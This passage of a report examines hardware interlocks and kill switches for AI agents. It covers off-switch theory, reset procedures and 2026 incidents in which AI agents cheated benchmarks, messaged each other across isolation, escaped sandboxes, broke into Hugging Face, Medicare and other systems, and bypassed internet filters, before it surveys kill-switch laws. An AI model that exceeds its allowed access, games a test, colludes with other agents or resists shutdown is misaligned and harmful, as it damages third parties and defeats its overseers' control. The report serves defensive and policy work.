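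The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The agent must also ignore some interruptions while it learns, because constant interruptions could prevent it from exploring. The chance that an interruption works approaches certainty over time. In the schedule for the idealised agent, about 1 button press in 14 could still fail after a million steps. For Q-learning, designers can choose a lower failure rate, but the agent then explores interrupted situations more slowly. Orseau and Armstrong do not settle whether interruptions could become reliable faster.

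"Safely Interruptible Agents" says it is unclear whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and gives policy search as an example. Policy search adjusts an agent's behavior directly, without first learning the value of each action. This gap is serious because developers commonly train language-model agents with such methods.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but it is unsure how much the person values the action. If U is that value, and being switched off is worth 0, the robot's incentive to wait is

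D = E[pU] − max(E[U], 0)

where p is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If the person always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, D is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose an agent in Example B believes a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth 8, because that person would block the plan if it were bad. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the agent should wait as long as the person is wrong less than a third of the time.

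This result depends heavily on the agent's confidence. If the agent is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the agent does better by disabling the switch if the person is wrong more than about 2% of the time. HSE usually assumes that operators fail to act correctly 10% of the time.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their game also has only one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person first send the robot information about their preferences.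 It proves that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

Neither result can replace a physical barrier, because both describe agents that designers have successfully built in a particular way. An interlock is needed when training has gone wrong or an intruder has changed the model. In recent tests, some AI models have sometimes resisted shutdown. An open relay stops traffic whatever the model has learned, including about its operators. The two approaches work well together, because an agent with less reason to resist will probably make fewer attempts to defeat the interlock.

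### Sabotage and the authority to reset

The latch and the need for several people make a trip hard to reverse, so saboteurs could exploit the interlock. At the waterworks, an intruder could shut the AI system out of the controls by sending one message from inside the plant to an unlisted address. If a reset at the cluster takes eight hours, one false trip a week would keep the agents offline for almost 5% of the time. A patient attacker might also cause false trips until the staff lose trust in the interlock and bypass it.

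A single sensor or person should be able to trip the interlock, but resetting it should take several people. A saboteur who causes a false trip only puts the site into its safe state, whereas a false reset could reconnect a dangerous AI system. Guillotine's voting rules also make the isolation harder to relax than to tighten.

This reply justifies a strict reset, but it does not prevent false trips. How much they matter depends on the safe state. In both examples, a false trip mainly causes expense and extra work. If a trip would endanger people, the owner has chosen the wrong safe state, and an easier reset would not fix that.

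The owner can make sabotage harder by choosing triggers that outsiders can't easily reach. For example, a quota should count outgoing traffic, because anyone on the internet can send traffic in. The manual trip button should be inside the building, with a record of who pressed it. The owner shouldn't allow a quicker reset for trips that look like equipment faults, because attackers would then try to disguise their attacks as faults.

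Requiring more people also makes a reset slower. Suppose five people are authorised and each has an independent 50% chance of being able to reach the site within an hour. There is an 81% chance that at least two can come, but only a 50% chance that at least three can. Two people always on call would be better than a larger group that may not be available. If staff find the reset too slow, the owner should train more people and practise the procedure before considering a weaker rule.

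### A reset procedure for Example B

Suppose the cluster's daily data quota trips the interlock at 2 a.m. The owner could require these steps:

1. **Keep the cluster disconnected.** The engineer on duty checks with a test signal that every outside link is dead. From a computer outside the cluster, a colleague checks that outside services reject the agents' access keys.
2. **Save the evidence.** Staff write down the trigger from the logic solver's own display and copy the logs from the separate recorder. The agents stay paused until staff have copied their memory.
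3. **Assume an attack until the evidence shows another cause.** Someone outside the operations team leads the investigation and works from the original logs without AI help. If the same trigger has caused an unexplained trip before, the owner calls in outside specialists.
4. **Find out what left the building.** If an agent has copied data or started a program elsewhere, the owner warns the people responsible for those machines immediately.
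5. **Correct the cause.** If the trip was spurious, engineers fix the trigger through the normal procedure for changes, and nobody raises the quota just to get the cluster running. If they can't find the cause, they rebuild the agents' machines from trusted copies instead of restarting the old ones.
6. **Inspect the interlock.** Staff compare its settings with a copy kept offline. They check that the programming key is out, that no bypass is active and that no cable runs around a relay.
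7. **Get two approvals.** The operations manager and a security officer each sign a statement of what happened and why it is safe to reconnect. The security officer's pay and targets shouldn't depend on how much work the cluster does.
8. **Turn two keys at the relay box.** The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. With no agents running, staff use a test program to trip the interlock once more and confirm that every link goes dead. They then reset it again, remove the keys and store them separately.
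9. **Restart in stages.** A few agents get new access keys with limited permissions and one internet link with a low rate cap. If their traffic looks normal for a day, staff restore the rest.
10. **Go back to step 1 if the interlock trips again.** If the trigger is the same, a senior manager must also approve the next reset.

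## Whether an interlock would have stopped the 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers or bypassed limits on their internet access. Four of these incidents help in judging whether an interlock would have worked, because the published timelines show what the agents had permission to reach, what warnings appeared and when someone acted. All four happened during the companies' own testing or training, so they resemble the agent cluster in Example B rather than the waterworks.

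### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal server, which fetched them from public sources. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

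The agents were trying to get a passing score. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible, so many agents looked for ways to cheat. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

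OpenAI had several warnings before it stopped the agents:

| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The evaluations continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | Staff investigated and decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | The package server had failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July |
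| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |

In a separate online account, OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert didn't know how significant the agents' messages to each other were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

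Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's production computers at 04:38 on 11 July. Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing whose agents they were.

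Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the 19 July alert. Between the alert and the first attempt to stop them, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion, told Hugging Face, blocked the benchmark and temporarily denied all outgoing connections from that research environment. By 25 July, it had stopped training and running the model that did most of the hacking.

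OpenAI is the only source for the times of the alerts. Fortune (2026) points out that the company set the terms of the outside review. METR's review left out OpenAI's response and the later attack on its own systems, and METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### Anthropic's open link

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

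The tests were hacking exercises against fictional targets, and Claude was told it had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the machines were online. Claude therefore assumed, at least at first, that the real systems it found were part of the exercise.

One model, Opus 4.7, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third, a research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

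The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The first intrusions therefore went unnoticed for about three months, although the evidence was in the test records. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The first two victims Anthropic got in touch with hadn't noticed anything either.

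### The Medicare portal

In this case, OpenAI had deliberately given the agent internet access. On 18 June, the agent was researching public spending on medicine in what TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes as an internal capability evaluation. One of its sources was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The boundary there was a matter of permission, because the agent was allowed to use only what the portal offered the public.

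The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

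Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of old runs, so there was probably nothing left to stop. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that OpenAI notified the government on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

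### The training run of 20 September

The fourth case is the only one in which a developer had an automatic stop that should have triggered. An OpenAI agent was learning to answer hard research questions from a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report that, after a test question succeeded, the agent sent 18 more, including four that asked about other ways to reach the web.

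OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert and a staff member acknowledged it. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the staff member acknowledged the alert.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls the incident a failed kill switch. In safety engineering terms, it was closer to a failed trip (automatic shutdown), because the manual stop worked. The automatic shutdown also failed at the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, and operators stopped the reactor manually, though they needed seconds rather than the hours it took in 2026.

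### Would an interlock have helped?

The answers below are inferences from these timelines, not findings by OpenAI, Anthropic or METR. They also benefit from hindsight, since it is easy to choose a suitable trigger after reading about an attack.

| Case | Would a simple network trigger have fired? | Would the cut have been in time? | Could the work have continued in advisory-only mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
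| Hugging Face | Yes, if it watched the package server's own outside link | Yes, by about three days | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, if its rule was "no outside traffic" | Yes | No |
| Medicare | Probably not | No, because nothing would have caused a trip | Partly |
| 20 September | Only if it covered the overlooked path | Yes, after one message at most | No |

In the Hugging Face case, whether an interlock tripped would have depended on where its sensor was. A sensor between the sandboxes and the package server would have recorded only permitted traffic. A sensor on the server's outside link, with a list of approved package sources, would have tripped the interlock at 00:06 on 8 July, when agents opened a public bug-tracking page. That was 76 hours before they took anything from Hugging Face's production computers and, by the times Dubach gives, about 28 hours before they first gained full control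 of an outside machine, so almost any relay would have been fast enough. The same trigger would probably have fired on 26 May, when agents first used the package server to reach outside addresses.

A data quota would have been much less useful. The specification for Example B allows 500 gigabytes of outbound data a day. The largest file in OpenAI's timeline was 731 megabytes, and the agents were downloading it, which an outbound quota doesn't limit.

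Other work in the same research environment had legitimate internet access, so an interlock would have required a separate outside link for the cyber evaluations. That separation would also have made false alarms much rarer, because almost any outgoing message is suspicious when agents have no reason to contact the outside. An interlock is therefore much easier to use in a sealed test environment than in a cluster whose agents regularly browse the web.

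Another case supports the use of simple measurements. In its account of tests by outside organisations, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside services without permission during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute identified the activity after its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers.

On 20 September, a list of forbidden web addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the messages left through a supporting service that could still reach the internet. The interlock would have needed to cover that service too, and engineers who had overlooked it in their filters would probably have overlooked it again. The monitoring did detect the problem, and if its alert had opened a relay directly, the agent would have lost its connection hours earlier. But the interlock would then have depended on a monitor's judgement, which can produce false alarms.

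An interlock would have helped least in the Medicare incident. The address belonged to a public government website, the volume of data was small, and the network connection was open on purpose. Counting refusals might have revealed that the agent kept trying after its requests were refused, but websites routinely refuse harmless requests too.

If the network link stays open, a limit on how much agents write to outside sites could catch some larger incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A limit of 100 posts to one site would have stopped this early, but not the agent that wrote a single test file to the Medicare server.

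### What advisory-only mode would have added

Most of the work in these cases consisted of actions. An agent can't complete a hacking exercise without running code, and the September agent was learning by using tools. Putting these agents into advisory-only mode would have ended the tests and the training run. The Medicare agent could have summarized the figures it had already collected but couldn't have looked up more.

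Cutting only the outside links would have let the cyber tests continue, since they didn't officially need the internet and OpenAI could have loaded the necessary packages beforehand. But it would also have left the agents of 19 July free to keep attacking OpenAI's own systems. Cutting off their tools as well would have stopped these attacks, and if the alert had done so automatically at 12:03, the agents wouldn't have had time to read the 956 secrets. Removing their power to act would therefore have been as important as the network cut. Keeping the model available for advice would have added very little, which supports full shutdown as the default in Example B.

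### Would correct configuration have been enough?

One objection to an interlock is that these companies needed only better settings. The objection is strongest in Anthropic's case, where closing one open path would have prevented all three intrusions at much lower cost than an interlock. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. OpenAI says that either of the two blocks it added after 20 September would have prevented the agent's access.

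An interlock is meant for cases where the settings are wrong and nobody knows. Anthropic and Irregular believed for months that the test machines were offline. OpenAI believed that its September training run had no route to the live internet. An interlock that trips on any outside traffic would trip regardless of why the traffic got out.

But people can misconfigure an interlock too. If an engineer at Irregular had set up both the network and the interlock, believing that the exercise allowed internet access, the interlock would have allowed the traffic to real companies and left the network connected. This would be a common-cause failure, since one misunderstanding would have defeated both the network isolation and the interlock. A relay at Anthropic's own site might also have failed to block traffic that left through its partner's network.

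To avoid this, someone outside the team that sets up the network should write the interlock's rule based on the intended boundary. Before each evaluation, a test program should try to reach an outside address and confirm that the interlock cuts the link. If the network has no open path, the program should send its test message from just inside the relay so that it reaches the sensor.

Even without an interlock, a test program that tried to reach an outside address would probably have revealed Anthropic's open connection. It wouldn't have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server, because an ordinary test program doesn't attack the software around it. So the case for an interlock is stronger when a barrier fails under attack than when someone leaves a link open by mistake. Stricter configuration, such as giving the package server no outside link, could still have prevented the Hugging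 Face attack. OpenAI later removed the server from that research environment.

### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic said in July that it would expand its continuous monitoring of test records, improve its tools for investigating them and check outside vendors more rigorously. It was also discussing an independent review with METR. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports a temporary halt in AI training and organisational changes.

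OpenAI's August report describes larger changes to containment. High-risk agents must run inside virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent one around the whole cluster. Technical controls prevent these agents from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a restricted web cache that some tasks need. Other controls should prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits. This is close to the principle that an AI system shouldn't be able to reconfigure its interlock, though the controls OpenAI describes are mostly software.

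OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates in hindsight that the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company was also working on a heartbeat-like mechanism that would end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

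The failure on 20 September came 25 days after OpenAI published this plan. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff took about five times the allowed time. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. These conditions resemble a latch with a reset procedure, but people imposed them days after the incident.

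OpenAI also explained which part of its safety case had failed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false. Monitoring does seem to have detected the access, but that didn't stop the run. A stronger safety case would also state how quickly an alert must disconnect the agent, and include results from testing the whole process, from alert to disconnection.

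## What laws and official guidance require

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to change after the 2026 incidents. Governments have begun to set out how people should be able to stop an AI system, but the main American and European texts don't require an interlock that automatically disconnects the system from outside networks but still lets it give advice. Voluntary guidance for industrial plants comes closest. The bills and laws mostly cover cases where a person orders the system to be stopped.

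### Guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain helped write it. Much of it could apply directly to the waterworks in Example A.

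The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. They also want owners to set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when the AI's output is no longer accurate or safe enough. At the waterworks, one threshold could be a chlorine dose outside the approved range of 1 to 2 milligrams per litre. It would be triggered if an intruder raised the dose to 6, but not if an intruder only copied the plant's data.

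Data should leave the plant's network without giving the AI system a standing connection back in. Where data has to reach a business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfers, which an outward data diode would provide.

The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, and suggest reviewing an AI system's recommendations under the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. A waterworks that followed this advice strictly would always keep its AI system in advisory-only mode, so tripping the interlock would not remove any control over equipment. The interlock is for owners who have decided that direct control is worth the risk.

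In other ways the guidance is less demanding than an interlock specification. It doesn't specify whether the fallback should be automatic, how fast or reliable it should be, or who may return control to the AI system. It also doesn't call for a device that cuts outside network links when something goes wrong. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly for ordinary computer systems, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial plants.

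The agencies advise owners to ask vendors, before buying a product, whether it can run on site or without continuous internet access. This is especially useful for anyone planning an interlock, because a product that can't do either will stop giving advice as soon as the interlock trips.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is aimed at the developers of the largest models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The sponsors' draft of 13 July covers an AI system if its development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these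 definitions annually.

A covered company would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

When DHS wrote the detailed rules, it would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Disabling a capability is the closest of these to advisory-only mode, since a company could do it by taking away the model's tools. But DHS could decide not to require these measures.

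DHS could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include loss of control, interference with a shutdown instruction, and a model hiding its actions from a monitor, so DHS could issue an order before anyone was hurt. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that DHS would have no direct access to the company's servers and no universal off switch.

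Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the $20 million maximum would be about 15 times that. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider the order, and DHS would have five days to decide, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

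This process is too slow to replace an interlock. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face began extracting data just over three days after they reached the internet. The bill doesn't require the stopping mechanism to be physical or automatic, or to be tested regularly. DHS would have to verify a shutdown only after the company reported that it had carried out an order. That check would come too late to find a fault like the one in Salem's breakers before an emergency.

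The bill would also probably not have covered the incident that prompted it, because a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an identical attack wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. A government lawyer could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as a test in a controlled environment, and that agents on Hugging Face's servers had left that environment. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company would have a good argument that the incident still fell under that exception.

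Copies of a model on customers' own machines create another difficulty. The AI system in Example A runs at the waterworks, so its developer could stop it remotely only by keeping a permanent connection into the plant, which CISA and its partners advise against. A licence that expired unless the developer renewed it would remove the need for that connection. However, if the interlock cut the vendor link, the licence would eventually expire and the staff would lose the model's advice.

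The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, and would let the company decide when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The objection blocked this fast route but did not defeat the bill.

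The Stop Rogue AI Act is about organisations that use agents. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write for finding agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents. For Example B, this would encourage the owner to keep the complete list of agents and access keys that a trip needs to revoke them all reliably.

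Gottheimer's office says he and Mike Lawler introduced that bill on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills awaiting formal introduction.

WLRN also reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because it applies to development, this act seems more likely than the AI Kill Switch Act to cover internal tests. But an official would still have to recognise the danger and issue an order.

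### California's order

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security. The order doesn't require a kill switch. It asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on whether state law should require one for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom left the design open, saying that "kill switch" means "a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*.

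The AI Kill Switch Act has no proof test, but continuing verification would work like one. An outside tester would also have less reason than the company to overlook a failure. But even five years of monthly tests without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 5% on the switch's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

The verifiers also have to be established first, and Newsom's order gives a state agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations that want to do this work. Federal law might then limit what California can require. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding new duties on third-party audits, although one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that give more protection.

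### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, unlike the American bills, is already law. Its Articles 14 and 15 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying water. The AI system in Example A would probably qualify, because a wrong chlorine dose endangers people's health. The agents in Example B generally wouldn't, unless someone used them for a purpose on the act's list of high-risk uses.

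Article 14 deals with human oversight. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This is a manual kill switch, and engineers would recognise the safe-state requirement from industrial safety. At the waterworks, switching off the AI system wouldn't be enough unless conventional controllers took over the pumps and dosing. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide recommendations. That requirement would still be relevant after an interlock had switched the system to advisory-only mode.

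Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults. Companies may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Automatically switching to conventional control would be one way to comply, but companies may choose another. For water supply and most other listed uses, the AI system's provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to test the stop button.

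These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the act's own list, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

| Text | What starts the action | Physical or software | Partial or total | Who tests it | Binding? |
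|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and ASD guidance | A threshold that the owner sets | Either | Fallback for each process | The owner | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company's decision or a DHS order | Either | Both | DHS, after an order | Only if Congress passes it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation's decision | Mostly software | Partial, for each agent | Left to the NIST standards | Only for federal agencies and contractors, if Congress passes it |
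| California's order | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | An independent organisation, continually | Only if the state changes its law |
| EU AI Act | A person using a stop button | Either | A halt in a safe state | Usually the provider | Yes, from the dates above |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Tom's Hardware reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for every customer. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

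*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut the models down because of their hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware reports instead that the controls applied only to some users, and that the shutdown for everyone else was a side effect.

The sponsors use the case to argue for a clearer legal power, and it is a reason to have graded measures available. But a graded power wouldn't have solved Anthropic's practical problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to suspend a particular user, which doesn't help if the company can't tell which users the order covers. An order to disable the models' hacking abilities might have been less disruptive, if Anthropic could separate those abilities from ordinary programming.

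An interlock has the same limit, because it can only separate what engineers have already wired separately. If all the agents in Example B share one internet link, one misbehaving agent will cause the interlock to disconnect every customer. If the owner divides the cluster into ten groups, each with its own link, relay and access keys, a trip could disconnect only a tenth of the agents. The groups would also need separate internal networks, because otherwise an agent could get out through another group's link.

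The suspension also shows why customers need their own fallback. A waterworks that relied on Fable 5 through the cloud would have lost both the model's control and its advice for almost three weeks, even though nothing at the plant had failed.

### Arguments for and against a mandate

Supporters of a mandate argue that no law guarantees that developers can stop their own models. Lieu's office quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, as saying that Congress should act before a crisis. The September incident at OpenAI supports this argument, because an automatic stop failed when staff expected it to work. It also suggests that a law should require tests of such mechanisms, since OpenAI already had one.

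Companies may also invest too little in stopping their agents if nobody requires it. The owner of Example B pays for every spurious trip, but much of the harm from a missed trip falls on other people. The owner therefore has a reason to set the data quota too high or to put off a drill that would interrupt customers' work.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares a kill switch to a car's brakes. He expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to build the switch even without a law, so his argument is a better case for interlocks than for requiring them.

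Opponents worry about disruption. Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The high cost and revenue thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act partly address this concern, but a hospital could still depend on a covered model. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the draft requires only that its emergency orders be proportionate to the incident.

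A government could also misuse the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were "far more likely" to use the measure in the wrong ways. The draft requires DHS to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither has to agree. It also requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal to a federal court, though a company might lose days of business before the court ruled.

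The principle that an interlock should be easy to trip and hard to reset is less convincing when a government orders the shutdown, because a mistaken order against a widely used model could interrupt work at thousands of organisations at once. National officials therefore need to pass stronger checks before ordering a shutdown than staff do before pressing a button inside one building.

Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop there. This is a real risk if the law requires only that a switch exist, because a company could comply with a software command that nobody has tried for a year. Requiring a measured stopping time and regular independent tests would make this harder, but would also cost more.

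The last objection is that a switch might not work on a distributed system. Semafor notes that models can try to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the government would still need private companies to cooperate. These points favor disconnecting a system before it escapes over relying on a switch afterward.

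A narrower mandate could avoid many of these problems by requiring automatic, independently tested interlocks in sealed test environments. No hospital or waterworks depends on the machines in those environments, and no official would have to decide when to trip the interlock. The AI Kill Switch Act instead excludes incidents during structured tests and concentrates on models that customers already use.
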